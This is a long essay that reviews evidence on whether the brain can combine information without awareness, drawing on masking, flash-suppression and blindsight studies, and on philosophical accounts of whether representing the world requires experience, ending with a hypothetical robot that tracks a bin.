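| Hidden by masks | 25 | 1,415 milliseconds | 1,414 milliseconds |

The results for the hidden pairs were about 34 times more likely if those pairs had no effect than if they had one, though this ratio depends partly on how large an effect the researchers expected. However, unconscious effects often fade quickly, and the second pair took two seconds to appear fully, so an early effect might have faded before people responded.

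The researchers therefore also recorded brain activity, looking for the N400, a negative wave that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word or picture and is usually larger when the item does not fit its context. Twelve people who could see the pairs showed a different N400 for unrelated objects than for related ones. Two groups of 24 and 45 people who could not see the pairs showed no convincing difference, and a program could not distinguish related from unrelated pairs using these groups' brain activity.

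### Combining hidden words

Experiments on words have a similar history. Hirschhorn, Kahane and colleagues (2021), in *Windows of Integration Hypothesis Revisited*, describe a 2014 experiment in which Simon van Gaal and colleagues masked an adjective paired with either "very" or "not". If the brain recognised only the adjective, it would respond to "very good" and "not good" in the same way, so a different response would suggest that it had combined the two words. Van Gaal and colleagues found a similar N400 effect whether or not people could see the pair, and took this as evidence that the brain can combine words unconsciously.

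The inference depends on what the N400 measures. Some researchers think it reflects the brain combining meanings, but others think it reflects how easily the brain retrieves a word's meaning from memory. If the second view is right, the hidden words may have made some meanings easier to retrieve without the brain combining the words into a phrase.

Claims about longer phrases have less experimental support. In 2012, Sklar and colleagues reported that hidden nonsensical sentences such as "I ironed coffee" broke through suppression sooner than sensible ones. Rabagliati and colleagues could not reproduce this in 2018, either with whole sentences or with two-word phrases. Mongelli and colleagues masked a subject and a verb and then showed a picture. The brain's response to the picture was the same whether or not the hidden words described it correctly.

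Suppression may even prevent the brain from processing the meaning of a single word. In *Frequent Words Do Not Break Continuous Flash Suppression Differently from Infrequent or Nonexistent Words*, Heyman and Moors (2014) found that real words reached awareness no sooner than invented ones. If the brain doesn't process the meanings of suppressed words, it has nothing to combine, and the failed experiments on sentences would be less informative about whether it can combine meanings without awareness.

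| What people would have to combine | Evidence when it is hidden |
|---|---|
| Two words from one category, such as "pear" and "orange" | Faster responses than to unrelated words |
| "Very" or "not" with an adjective | A brain response similar to the one for visible words |
| A subject and a verb | No response to whether they fit a picture |
| A sentence of four or five words | An early positive result that others could not reproduce |
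| An object and its scene | Two early positive results that others could not reproduce |

The evidence is strongest for the simplest combinations, but even some of those effects may not require combination. The word "pear" can activate "orange" in memory by itself. Hirschhorn and colleagues raise the same doubt about a study in which people processed hidden Chinese characters from a familiar idiom, because the brain might recognise the idiom as a single item, as people recognise a common word without spelling it out.

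A study of word puzzles shows how an effect can look more sophisticated than it is. People had to find a word that goes with three others, such as "apple" for "pine", "crab" and "sauce". They did better if the same three words had appeared beforehand, hidden by suppression, but only on puzzles they said they had solved step by step rather than in a flash. The experimenters concluded that each hidden word had activated its own associations, which people then used in their search, and that people had not combined the three words while they were hidden.

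### Complexity and novelty

In 2014, Mudrik, Faivre and Koch drew a general conclusion from these studies: the brain can integrate some kinds of information without awareness, but is more likely to need awareness as stimuli become more complex or novel. Without awareness, the brain combines things only if they are close enough in space, time or meaning. They call these limits "windows" and think that awareness makes the windows larger.

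For novelty, they proposed that people must first combine things consciously, which builds connections the brain can later use without awareness. Some of the evidence comes from chess. Experimenters briefly showed people a masked board of nine squares with a king and another piece on it. Whether the hidden piece was attacking the king affected the later responses of experts but not of novices. Experts had no advantage when the task was to notice whether a knight or rook stood on a black or white square, which chess players don't practise. So the experts could process a hidden relation only if they already knew it well.

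People who hear "ba" while watching someone's lips say "ma" often report hearing "na". When experimenters hid the lips by flash suppression, the mismatch still slowed people's responses to whatever came next, but they reported the sound that had played. Their brains had apparently registered the conflict without combining the two signals into a new sound.

Mudrik, Faivre and Koch also used this idea to reinterpret the odd scenes. An unconscious brain might register that a green object does not fit a basketball game but be unable to identify it as a watermelon. The scene would then be hard to process, which might bring it to awareness sooner, but the brain would never have represented players with a watermelon. It would have detected a simple kind of novelty, but not an unfamiliar combination. However, other researchers have failed to reproduce the effect, so this explanation is now largely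 unnecessary.

In their 2021 review, Hirschhorn and colleagues, including Mudrik and Faivre, checked the rule against newer studies. They found that the claim about small windows held up well, but the evidence that large ones require awareness was suggestive but not sufficient. That evidence was strongest for meaning. Most studies of space found unconscious integration across less than 3 degrees of the visual field, about the width of two fingers at arm's length. Results for larger areas were mixed. In one study of time, the brain responded to unexpected pictures in a series that people were unaware of, even though the items it had to compare were 3.3 seconds apart. That window seems very large, but the brain only had to detect a deviation, which requires little understanding of meaning.

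The review is limited because its writers accepted each study's own interpretation and didn't combine the results statistically. They also sorted the studies by space, time and meaning, with no separate category for novelty. In 2014, Mudrik, Faivre and Koch had complained that nobody had varied novelty in steps for both seen and unseen stimuli, and the review describes no later study that did.

More recent results support the part of the rule about complexity but create a problem for the part about novelty. If the brain can use stored associations without awareness, familiar pairs should be the easiest to relate. But familiar pairs such as a camera and a tripod, or a fish and a coral reef, had no measurable effect when people couldn't see one or both items. People who fail to relate even familiar things when they are hidden will presumably also fail with unfamiliar things, but novelty can't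 then be the reason they fail.

*What is consciousness and what it is for* makes the much stronger claim that unconscious systems can handle only "point-like" information, whereas when we consciously see a shape, even an unfamiliar one, we know at once how it fills the space around it. The studies of small windows count against this. In one of them, a cube that people were unaware of changed how they saw the orientation of a later cube, which suggests that their brains had combined the first cube's parts into a solid shape. People may know the layout of an unfamiliar image better when they are aware of it, but they seem able to know something about its layout without awareness.

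### Learning unfamiliar combinations

A brain can also treat two things as belonging together because it has learned that one follows the other. If a tone regularly comes before a puff of air to the eye, people begin to blink at the tone. In delay conditioning, the tone is still playing when the puff arrives. In trace conditioning, the tone stops half a second or more before the puff, so the brain has to keep some trace of it across the gap.

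In *Classical Conditioning and Brain Systems* (1998), Robert Clark and Larry Squire compared delay conditioning, in which the tone and the puff overlap, with trace conditioning, in which a gap separates them. Patients with amnesia caused by damage to the hippocampus and nearby areas learned normally in delay conditioning but not in trace conditioning. The healthy people who learned in trace conditioning were those who could later say that the tone predicted the puff. In delay conditioning, this awareness made no difference. Clark and Squire concluded that only trace conditioning requires awareness.

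In *The Role of Awareness in Pavlovian Conditioning* (2002), Peter Lovibond and David Shanks disputed the contrast between delay and trace conditioning. They argued that many tests of awareness were too insensitive and that good evidence for conditioning without awareness was lacking, even for delay conditioning. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about delay conditioning. Neither thinks people commonly learn across a gap between stimuli without awareness.

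But awareness in these experiments means knowing that the tone predicts the puff. Everyone heard the tones and felt the puffs. The experiments suggest that people who learn across a gap between tone and puff also have information they can report, which is access consciousness. A machine could bridge the gap by storing the tone for a second, and nobody would suppose that this storage required experience.

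In 2009, Tristan Bekinschtein and colleagues tested trace conditioning in patients who were vegetative or minimally conscious. Some of the vegetative patients learned to respond to the tone, but healthy people under anaesthesia did not. Either people can learn to link stimuli across a time gap without awareness, or those patients had some awareness that their doctors had missed, which is the same difficulty as with the local–global test.

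In *The Evolution of the Sensitive Soul* (2019), Eva Jablonka and Simona Ginsburg proposed that what they call unlimited associative learning is a sign that an animal has at least minimal consciousness. An animal has this ability if it can learn about a new compound stimulus, such as an unfamiliar combination of colour, shape and smell, as something different from its parts. It must also be able to connect events across a gap in time, build on what it has already learned, and change the value it gives a stimulus when circumstances change. The learning is unlimited because there are far more possible combinations than the animal could ever meet.

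Ginsburg and Jablonka argue that an animal could not learn like this without several other abilities that researchers associate with consciousness, such as binding features together, selecting what to attend to, and sharing information between brain systems. They therefore treat this kind of learning as a marker that minimal consciousness has fully evolved. They find such learning in most vertebrates and in some arthropods and molluscs, including octopuses.

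A marker of consciousness need not depend on consciousness. Hair, for example, is a good marker of mammals, whose females make milk, but no animal needs milk glands to grow hair. Open-ended learning and experience may have evolved together because both depend on the same brain organisation. Such learning is a marker of experience in animals that evolved on Earth, but does not necessarily indicate experience in a program. Kanerva's vectors can represent an unfamiliar compound as different from its parts, and a program could attach a value to that representation and revise the value later.

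People might need experience for this kind of learning even if programs don't. The most direct test would be to hide unfamiliar compounds from people and see whether they learn about them. Mudrik, Faivre and Koch found only a few studies in which people formed new associations with something hidden, and in most of these the reward or punishment was visible. The experiments also repeated a small set of stimuli many times, so the stimuli soon stopped being new. There were some exceptions, such as an experiment in which sleepers learned to associate tones with smells. A 2018 study reported that awake people associated hidden words with each other, even when one was printed and the other spoken. But many results in this field have failed to replicate, so this study alone isn't strong evidence.

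### Missing experience or a weak signal

If people cannot relate a hidden fish to a hidden reef, that may be because they have no experience of the reef, or because its signal is too weak or brief for the brain to do much with it. Experimenters hide things by showing them briefly, reducing their contrast or presenting something else that interferes with them, and all of these can reduce the brain's response as well as awareness. Mudrik, Faivre and Koch concede that this makes the smaller effects of hidden stimuli harder to interpret.

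Tal and colleagues controlled for part of this by showing the scene for 33 milliseconds whether or not people saw it. But a mask that comes immediately also leaves the brain less time to process the scene undisturbed than one that comes 100 milliseconds later. The experiments on pairs of objects had a similar difference in mask timing, and in one of them the researchers also adjusted the contrast for each person to keep the objects hidden. If relating two objects takes more than a few tens of milliseconds of undisturbed processing, these experiments would have produced the same results even if experience contributed nothing.

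Comparing ways of hiding a stimulus provides a better test. When two targets appear in quick succession, people often miss the second because they are still occupied with the first. This failure, called the attentional blink, lets experimenters hide a stimulus without making it fainter. In 2017, Johannes Fahrenfort and three colleagues hid an arrangement of separate pieces that normally makes people see an illusory shape. People's brains still combined the pieces across more than 7 degrees of the visual field during the attentional blink, but not when a mask hid the pieces.

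People failed to report the shape in both cases, but only the mask interfered with the signal. This suggests that a lack of signal, not a lack of awareness, stops the brain from combining the pieces. Flash suppression seems to interfere even more than masking, since Hirschhorn and colleagues report several cases in which the brain integrated masked stimuli but not suppressed ones. If a lack of awareness fully explained these failures, the method used to remove awareness should make no difference.

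A supporter of Lamme's theory can reply that a person who misses the shape because she is distracted still experiences it, without having access to it. Masking removes the experience too, because it disrupts the feedback between visual areas that the theory says experience requires. On this interpretation, the visual system combined the pieces into a shape exactly when the person experienced the shape, so the result supports a link between combining the pieces and experience.

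In the chess study, experts and novices received equally weak signals but only the experts responded to the threat, so signal strength alone can't explain the difference. A weak signal may be enough to activate a pattern already in memory but not to build a new one, just as a second of crackling radio can be enough to recognise a familiar song but not to learn a new one. This would explain the difficulty with novel combinations without giving phenomenal experience a special role.

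The two explanations may also be impossible to separate completely. Mudrik and colleagues (2025) suggest that conscious perception might begin when a pattern of brain activity becomes sharper. The sharper pattern would then attract attention, which would sharpen it further and make its phenomenal character clearer. If so, a signal too weak to support much processing would, for the same reason, be too weak to produce a clear experience.

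The weak-signal explanation seems the better of the two for masking and flash suppression, because it explains why different methods give different results without relying on a disputed theory of experience. An experimenter could test it further by showing the same faint scene many times, so that people saw it on some trials and missed it on others. If the scene affected their judgements only when they saw it, that would be some evidence that experience plays a role. But the brain's response would probably also be stronger on the trials when they saw it, so the experimenter would have to compare trials with equally strong early responses.

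## Blindsight and the claim that representing a world takes experience

When experimenters hide a picture from someone, they usually weaken its signal too. Studies of blindsight partly avoid this problem, because patients with the condition can face a bright light and still report seeing nothing. They have damage to the primary visual cortex, or V1, which receives most of the signals from the eyes. If they respond correctly to things they don't experience, their brains may be representing part of the outside world without experience. If there is something important they can't do with those things, that may show what experience is for. Some philosophers object to the first conclusion because they think nothing without experience can represent a world at all.

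### What Helen and the patients could do

Scientific American's *Uncanny Sight in the Blind* reports that doctors described residual vision in wounded soldiers as early as 1917, but organised research began only fifty years later. The eye sends signals to ten places in the brain. Weiskrantz (1996) points out in *Blindsight revisited* that the routes bypassing V1 contain five times as many fibres as the auditory nerve, so a brain without V1 still receives a good deal of visual information.

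In the 1960s, Weiskrantz removed nearly all of V1 from a rhesus monkey called Helen, who then seemed completely blind. Humphrey (2025), in *Phenomenal consciousness*, recalls that as Weiskrantz's student he sat with her and gave her treats for any attempt to use her eyes. Within hours she was reaching for pieces of apple in his hand, and within a week she would touch a small flashing light. Seven years later she could run around an arena, avoid obstacles and pick up peanuts from the floor.

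Her sight never became normal. In *Vision in a monkey without striate cortex*, Humphrey (1974) concluded that she had kept "ambient vision" but permanently lost "focal vision". Roughly, she could tell where things were but could not recognise faces or food by sight. When something frightened her, she stumbled about as if in the dark. Humphrey thinks she had the capacity for ambient vision from the start but did not use it until he coaxed her.

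Weiskrantz then tested a patient, DB, who was blind in half of his visual field after brain surgery. DB insisted that he saw nothing there, but when Weiskrantz persuaded him to guess, he could say where an object was and what shape it had, which greatly surprised him.

Another patient, GY, lost V1 on the left side of his brain in a road accident when he was eight. He could follow a moving target in his blind field with his hand. In one experiment, he pressed one of two keys to report which way a spot had moved, and one of two others to report whether he had any experience of it, however slight. As the contrast between the spot and its background fell, he reported awareness much less often, but he still judged the direction well. He could also judge the direction of slow spots without reporting any awareness of them.

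In a brain-imaging experiment described by the magazine Discover, GY judged striped patterns correctly about 75 per cent of the time on both his blind and his sighted side. The researchers had to lower the contrast on the sighted side to make the two sides equally difficult. His brain still responded much more strongly to the patterns he could see. This matters for the question about weak signals because processing was weaker on GY's blind side, in addition to experience being absent.

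GY also detected sudden changes in his blind field better than gradual ones. When a patch of light appeared gradually, he did no better than chance, but when the onset was slightly faster, he was almost perfect. This looks like a simple form of novelty detection, but it is not good evidence that he detected novelty without awareness, because he was typically aware of sudden stimuli in his blind field, even though he said he did not exactly see them.

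A third patient, TN, lost V1 on both sides after two strokes at age 52. *Looming sensitive cortical regions without V1 input* reports that he could not detect any of the small white circles researchers flashed at 64 positions in front of him. In 2008, other researchers told him that a cluttered corridor was empty and asked him to walk down it without his cane. He reluctantly agreed and steered around the obstacles. Hanover College, which hosts a video of the walk, notes that a researcher followed behind in case he stumbled.

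### Whether the patients see a little

These cases show perception without experience only if the patients did not experience what they detected. Phillips (2020) argues that they do have conscious vision in the "blind" area, but don't report it because it is so degraded and so unlike normal sight. In a published debate, Phillips and Block discuss the difficulty behind this argument, which they call the "problem of the criterion".

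Signal detection theory shows how the explanation could work. Suppose a patient's sensitivity in the blind area, d′, is 1. If he has to choose which of two places a light appeared in, his chance of being right is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ gives the proportion of a normal curve below a value. This is Φ(0.71), or about 76 per cent, which is close to GY's score. Suppose the experimenter then asks whether he sees a light, and he says yes on only 2 per cent of the trials that have one. His z(H) is −2.05, so his z(F) must be −3.05, and his criterion c is 2.55. He would look like a typical blindsight patient even if he had faintly seen many of the lights.

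That is a very strict criterion. In the experiment by Fahrenfort and colleagues, fines for false alarms raised the criterion only to 0.73. However, their participants had normal sight. A patient who compares a faint impression on one side with vivid sight on the other has a better reason to say that he sees nothing.

Finer measures of awareness support Phillips in some patients. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing?*, reproduced the usual signs of blindsight in a patient, GR, then found evidence that she had severely degraded conscious vision instead. Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016), in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, tested another patient, SL, who did better than chance on trials when she said she was guessing. When she could use the four steps of the Perceptual Awareness Scale, she did better than chance only if she reported at least some awareness. The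 wording of the question matters too. *The nature of blindsight* reports that some patients do better when researchers ask whether they are "aware" of something rather than whether they "see" it.

Weiskrantz thought that earlier experiments had answered the objection about criteria, because changing a patient's criterion for reporting a light did not alter his sensitivity to lights in the blind field. This shows that his brain detects the light, but not that he has no experience of it, since a stricter criterion would leave sensitivity unchanged on Phillips's account as well. Weiskrantz had a better answer to the objection that light might be scattering into the sighted area. Patients could detect a light in the blind field but not when it fell on the eye's natural blind spot, although scattered light should have helped them in both places.

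Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig tried to get around verbal reports by testing monkeys that had lost V1 on one side and could still locate lights in their blind field. They trained the animals, using only the sighted side, to press a separate panel when no light appeared. When a light then appeared on the blind side, the monkeys pressed the "no light" panel. This matches what human patients say, but it has the same weakness, because a monkey that experienced something faint and strange might also classify it as more like a blank than like the bright lights it had trained on.

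Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, accept that some patients keep some awareness of some stimuli. But they argue that in other cases awareness has fallen much further than sensitivity would predict, and that a change of criterion can itself be a change in perception. This seems a fair reading of the evidence, but it defines blindsight relative to performance, and a patient whose awareness is poor for her level of performance may still have some experience. Phillips (2021), in *Scepticism about Unconscious Perception is the Default Hypothesis*, would put the burden of proof on anyone who claims she has none.

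The dispute affects arguments on both sides. If GY faintly experiences the moving spots, he is not an example of perceiving the world without experience, and a complete lack of experience can't explain why he fails to make ordinary use of what he perceives.

### The argument that experience puts information to use

The psychologist Anthony Marcel described a thirsty blindsight patient who would not reach for a glass of water in his blind field. Marcel and several others, including Baars and Flanagan, concluded from such cases that consciousness of a stimulus enables people to use information about it to reason and decide what to do. The patient's guesses show that his brain has this information, but he isn't conscious of the stimulus and doesn't use the information in these ways. On this argument, the glass affects his brain without becoming part of the world in which he can look for something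 to drink.

Marcel's famous example of a blindsight patient who doesn't reach for a glass of water is questionable. Block (1995), in *Confusion about consciousness*, says readers have to allow Marcel some "poetic license", because blindsight patients do not seem to perceive shapes well enough to pick out a glass. If so, the patient fails to reach for the water because his brain hasn't identified it.

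Patients also do more without prompting than the argument suggests. *Unconscious knowledge*, a survey, points out that nobody tells a patient to avoid obstacles as he walks, so avoidance shows more independence than a forced guess. TN once returned a researcher's smile. But *Neural correlates of body and face perception* reports that he walks with a stick and needs another person to guide him. Apparently, his brain can use information about an obstacle to steer his body, but he cannot use it to plan a route.

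Block's main objection would apply even if Marcel's patient existed exactly as described. The patient lacks both experience of the glass and access to the information about it, and the lack of access alone would explain why he does not reach for the water. The argument therefore credits experience with what access does, as Searle's argument about Penfield's epileptic patients did. The argument would need evidence from someone like Block's imaginary superblindsight patient, who would have access to the information without experiencing the glass. If he still did not reach for the water, experience would look useful.

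Selmer Bringsjord tried to repair the argument in a 1997 commentary. He agreed that the bare inference is bad, because if Jones loses his watch in the same week that he loses the ability to recognise faces, it doesn't follow that watches help people recognise faces. So he added the premise that there must be some independent reason to think the lost thing plays a central part in the lost ability, such as a record of failed attempts to reproduce the ability in systems without it.

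With this premise the argument is valid, but it is harder to apply to blindsight. Engineers have built machines that detect objects and use the information to plan. Bringsjord himself expected cars to drive themselves with "computation devoid of P-consciousness" (P-consciousness is Block's term for experience). He thought his argument worked for creative writing because no program could then write good fiction. That premise was much safer in 1997 than it is now, and the argument never had an equivalent premise about reaching towards a glass.

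Some philosophers reject the distinction between experience and access, on which Block's objection depends. Kobes (1995), in *Access and what it is like*, argues that Block's examples do not separate the two, and that on a plausible reading both terms name the same thing. If Kobes is right, the patient's loss of access is his loss of experience, and the argument that experience has a function succeeds. But it succeeds only because experience would then be just access, and a machine with access would have experience too. *Superblindsight, Inverse Anton, and tweaking A-consciousness further* (2004) makes the narrower objection that even superblindsight would not be a case of access without experience.

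Real cases of access without experience are hard to find. Bogen (1997), in *An example of access-consciousness without phenomenal consciousness?*, suggests a possible one in people whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected. The right hemisphere can guide rational action using information that the patient, whose speech the left hemisphere controls, denies having. If the right hemisphere had no experience, this would be access without experience. But Bogen, who knew many of these patients, believed that the right hemisphere did have experience.

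TN may be closer to superblindsight than DB was. *Blindsight colour perception opens up new questions about vision* (Young, 2025) describes a study in which an experimenter put a red block and a green block on a table and asked TN to reach for the red one. TN insisted he could not see any blocks. When asked to try again, he looked down, said "it's here", and grasped the red block in a single movement. With other objects, he sometimes took up to a minute, turning them at various distances from his eyes, before a colour suddenly "pierced" his eye. He was good at finding red but could not pick out green.

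Humphrey interprets TN as having access to what he sees without visual sensations, but the original report supports this less than he needs. In *On the bright side of blindsight*, De Gelder, Humphrey and Pegna (2024) say that TN reported full awareness of the colour, and according to Young, they believe he was responding to it much as he had before he went blind. That sounds like an experience of red. TN may therefore have regained access and experience together, as Schacter's model would predict.

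### Humphrey on what sensation adds

Humphrey separates two kinds of mental representation. Perception represents what is happening in the outside world, for example that a bird is singing. Sensation represents what is happening to the subject and how she feels about it, such as a sweet taste on her tongue that she finds sickly. He holds that only sensation has phenomenal qualities. On this view, DB perceived the objects in his blind field but had no sensation of the light from them.

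The distinction implies that a creature can represent a world without experience. Humphrey thinks most animals do. A frog catches insects using the same ancient pathway that Helen relied on, and he infers that the frog sees them without experiencing anything. He thinks frogs, bees and octopuses have "cognitive consciousness", meaning they can bring information together in a global workspace and choose between actions, but that only mammals and birds feel anything. In old films of Helen, he has found moments when she seems to be choosing. In one, she looks at a peanut just out of reach, prepares to stretch out her arm and then holds back.

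Humphrey thinks experience provides a self. He notes that DB did not feel that his ability to see belonged to him, or that his correct guesses had anything to do with him. Humphrey then asks what would happen if someone lost all sensation, not just sensation in part of her vision. He thinks she would not feel that any of her perceptions were hers, and would lose her sense of being someone. So a woman without sensations could still represent the scrape as coming from outside the window, but not as something she was hearing.

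Humphrey also proposes how sensation evolved. In his account, early animals responded to a stimulus by wriggling towards or away from it. Later ones kept a copy of the command for that response, which their brains used to represent what the stimulus meant for them. When the visible response was no longer useful, the commands began to act on the brain's own map of the body. This created a feedback loop whose activity could continue for a while and settle into complex patterns, which the brain interprets as sensations with phenomenal qualities. Humphrey suggests that warm blood helped, because nerves conduct nearly three times as fast at mammalian body temperature as at 15°C, which makes such loops easier to sustain. He admits that the story is "something of a try-on" and can be only partly right.

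Humphrey's own article weakens the evidence about ownership. To explain why DB denied seeing things when Helen apparently knew what she saw, he suggests that the normal vision on DB's good side dominated and kept him from recognising what he could perceive on the other. If so, DB may have disowned his guesses because of the contrast with his good side, not because he lacked sensations. TN, who has no good side, comments unprompted on what he perceives. That looks a lot like owning it, even if he lacks visual sensations, as Humphrey says.

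In *The value of consciousness*, Moncoucy, Dołęga and colleagues (2025) propose that experience has a different function, which is to indicate to an organism how good or bad its situation is. They cite people with pain asymbolia, who can say where an injury is but lack the unpleasant feeling that usually comes with it, do not care about the injury and make little attempt to protect themselves. If Moncoucy and colleagues are right, experience does more to explain why the woman minds the scrape than how she locates it. They accept that the same processes could run without experience, but only as a logical possibility.

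### Whether correlations can be about anything

Humphrey assumes that a frog can represent an insect without experience, but several philosophers would deny this. The rings in a tree trunk correlate with the tree's age, but they don't represent anything to the tree. A frog has cells that respond to small, dark, moving things. Insects, food and moving specks normally occur together in a pond, so correlations alone don't show which of them the cells represent. The woman's hearing raises a similar problem. Activity in her auditory cortex correlates with something scraping outside, but it correlates at least as well with the vibration of her eardrums, and nobody thinks she hears her eardrums.

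Terence Horgan and John Tienson (2002), in *The Intentionality of Phenomenology and the Phenomenology of Intentionality*, argue that experience supplies what correlations lack. When someone sees a red ball on a table, part of what the experience is like is that a ball seems to be there. No one could have exactly that experience without the world seeming that way to them. They conclude that experience has content that does not depend on any connection to the surroundings, which philosophers call phenomenal intentionality. A brain in a vat with the same experiences would therefore share this content, even if it had never been near a ball.

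Uriah Kriegel, in *The Sources of Intentionality* (2011), gives experience an even more central role, as the only original source of aboutness. He holds that an unconscious state has only derived aboutness, which it gets because an ideal interpreter would treat it as being about something. Words on a page get their meaning from people in a roughly similar way. Kriegel could therefore say that the frog's cells represent an insect, but only because of how a conscious interpreter would make sense of the frog.

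The view is most persuasive when someone considers her own experience, since it is hard to imagine hearing a scrape from the window that doesn't seem to come from anywhere. But the experience of a brain in a vat would present a window and a street without connecting the brain to any actual window. To place a sound correctly, the woman needs a connection with her surroundings that phenomenal intentionality alone does not provide. Experience also may not settle every question that correlations leave open. The feel of hearing something scrape may not determine whether the experience presents a bin, a moving surface or just a disturbance out there.

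### Campbell on the idea of an independent object

John Campbell, in *Reference and Consciousness* (2002), gives experience a different role. He says that in ordinary perception the object itself is part of the experience, and that this is how people come to understand that objects exist independently of them. He therefore does not think of experience as an inner state that a brain in a vat could share. When the woman sees a bin in the road, she is aware of the thing that explains why the road is blocked, and she can understand that it would still block the road if she closed her eyes.

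Campbell tests the idea on words such as "that". Suppose someone points into a crowd and remarks on "that woman", but his listener cannot pick her out. The listener might guess correctly where she is, and could even point to her, without knowing which person the speaker means. Campbell thinks conscious attention to her would give the listener this knowledge. Similarly, a blindsight patient could guess the position of a block and form the description "whatever is there on my left", but would not know what "that block" refers to in the way a sighted person does.

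This claim is about understanding and allows for a great deal of perception without experience. It also depends on how we describe the patient's problem. A patient who has to guess has little access to the block, so Block's objection applies again. To support Campbell, we would need someone with superblindsight who could keep track of the block, reason about it and correct mistakes about it, but who still did not know which block was meant. It is hard to say what that person would lack other than the experience.

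Campbell could reply that tracking an object and predicting its effects are not the same as understanding why those effects occur, and that experiencing the object provides this understanding. But people also have the idea of independent objects that nobody can experience, such as electrons, which they can learn about through theories. Campbell can say that the idea has to start with objects that are experienced before theories can extend it. That may well be how people acquire the idea, but it would not follow that every creature has to acquire it that way.

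### Dretske on information and function

Fred Dretske tried to build representation from materials that are inadequate according to the phenomenal view. He defined information strictly in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). A signal carries the information that something is so only if its probability is 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, and less than 1 given that knowledge alone. A whistling scrape that comes from a bin 95 per cent of the time does not carry the information that there is a bin.

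Information in this sense cannot be false, but representations can, so Dretske added the idea of function. A fuel gauge has the function of indicating how much fuel is in the tank, so it misrepresents the amount when its needle sticks at "full". Engineers gave the gauge that function, but natural selection and learning can also give functions to brain states. In Dretske's account of learning, an internal state that indicates a condition comes to control a movement because it indicates that condition, and the state thereby acquires the function of indicating it. In *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995), he explained experience itself as a kind of representation, which reverses the order that Horgan and Tienson proposed.

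Appealing to function helps explain what the frog's cells represent, but it doesn't obviously settle the question. The cells might have the function of indicating food, since insects helped the frog's ancestors survive by being food, or of indicating small moving specks, since those are what the cells responded to. A biologist could describe the function either way. Dretske needs a principled way to choose between these descriptions, and he also needs to explain why perception is about distant objects rather than the signals they cause at the eye.

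### Size constancy

Perceptual constancies offer part of an answer. A constancy is an ability to represent a property as staying the same while the signals it produces at the senses change. For example, people do not usually see a bin as shrinking when it rolls away from them, although its image on the retina gets smaller. If θ is the angle that an object takes up at the eye and D is its distance, the visual system can recover its width, w:

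w = 2D × tan(θ/2)

A bin 60 centimetres wide takes up 5.7 degrees of the visual field at 6 metres and 2.9 degrees at 12 metres. A box half as wide also takes up 2.9 degrees at 6 metres. A system that stored only the angle would treat the distant bin and the nearby box as the same size, and would treat the bin as smaller when it was farther away.

| Object | Distance | Angle at the eye | Width computed from both |
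|---|---|---|---|
| Bin | 6 metres | 5.7 degrees | 60 centimetres |
| Bin | 12 metres | 2.9 degrees | 60 centimetres |
| Box | 6 metres | 2.9 degrees | 30 centimetres |

The system needs a separate clue to distance, such as the difference between the images in the two eyes. If it estimates that the box is 12 metres away, it will compute a width of 60 centimetres, which is wrong even though it registered the angle correctly. So the accuracy of the result depends on the object, not on the image.

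The calculation also helps Dretske explain how a state can carry information about an object without carrying information about the size of its image, a later link in the chain of causes. The state "60 centimetres wide" occurs with the bin at both distances, so someone who knew only that the system was in that state could infer the width but not the angle. A critic could correctly reply that the state still correlates with a long list of pairs, each made up of an angle and a clue to distance, but the system is useful because all these pairs go with a single width. An animal deciding whether it can fit through a gap needs to know the gap's width and has no use for the list.

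In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), Tyler Burge argues that constancies distinguish perception, which represents the world, from mere sensitivity, such as a plant's response to light. In his view, an animal with constancies can represent a thing's size or position objectively without being conscious, and without having any idea of objectivity, of itself or of how things appear to it.

Constancies are not quite enough for everything Burge calls perception. Phillips explains in *Consciousness and criterion* that, for Burge, an objective representation may belong only to a system inside an animal. The animal itself perceives when the representation is suitably connected to what the whole animal does, most clearly when it guides action. Burge cites blindsight patients and certain arthropods as cases of perception without consciousness.

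The blindsight evidence is weaker support for Burge than he suggests. If Phillips is right about degraded vision, the patients may be conscious of what they perceive. And GY could have judged the direction of a moving spot from changes in its image alone, which requires no constancy. Helen is a better example. If she held back from the peanut because it was too far away, her brain had represented its distance, which a brain needs to compute size. But Humphrey's film records a single observation, and Helen could not report what she experienced. The calculation in the table is stronger evidence for Burge's general point, since a camera, a rangefinder and a pocket calculator could do it.

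### One robot and several verdicts

Suppose a small robot that feels nothing patrols the street outside the woman's house. It has a camera, a rangefinder and a map of the street, which it either learned from its own movements, like the simulated agents that recover space from signals, or was given by its designers. The wind blows a bin down the road. The robot follows the bin at a fixed distance and computes its width as 60 centimetres all the way. When the bin rolls behind a van, the robot keeps updating its estimate of the bin's position and turns its camera to where the bin should come out. If the bin doesn't appear, the robot registers the mismatch and goes to look behind the van.

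| View | What the robot has | What the robot lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Horgan and Tienson | States that correlate with the bin and control its wheels | The content that only experience provides |
| Kriegel | States about the bin in a derived sense | Any aboutness of its own |
| Campbell | The ability to track the bin | An understanding of the bin as a thing independent of it |
| Dretske | A representation of the bin, if its states have the function of indicating it | Functions of its own, unless it acquired them by learning |
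| Burge | Size constancy and an objective representation of the bin | Consciousness, which representation does not require |
| Humphrey | Perception of the bin | Sensation, and a self that owns the perception |

Dretske might also object to the supposition that the robot feels nothing. If its states acquired the right functions and supplied information to something like beliefs, he would count some of them as experiences. Burge might ask whether the robot is enough of an individual to perceive anything, rather than just contain systems that represent things. Neither would need to add experience for the tracking to work.

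The robot would behave the same way whether or not the first two denials are true. Its signals would move its wheels in the same way with or without content, so Horgan and Tienson would never see it make a mistake in following the bin because it lacked content. Kriegel's ideal interpreter would predict its movements by treating it as if it represented the bin. This doesn't refute either view, since both are about what makes a state represent something, not what makes a robot move. But it does mean that failures in tracking could not be evidence for them.

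The robot does not behave as Campbell's denial might at first lead us to expect. A creature that did not treat objects as independent of itself might give up on the bin as soon as it went out of sight, but this robot goes to look for it. Designers could also have the robot record that the bin will block the road whether or not the camera is on. Campbell would say that the robot has stored this fact without understanding it. He would then have to find a task that requires the understanding and that the robot could not perform just by storing more facts and rules.

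Humphrey does expect experience to affect behaviour, because otherwise natural selection could not have favoured it. He suggests that animals with feelings will seek out sensations for their own sake and treat others as having selves like theirs, among other signs. A dog might roll in the wet grass for pleasure, while the robot crosses it only to reach the bin. These signs concern what a creature enjoys and how it regards itself and others, so a robot could lack all of them and still keep track of where the bin is.

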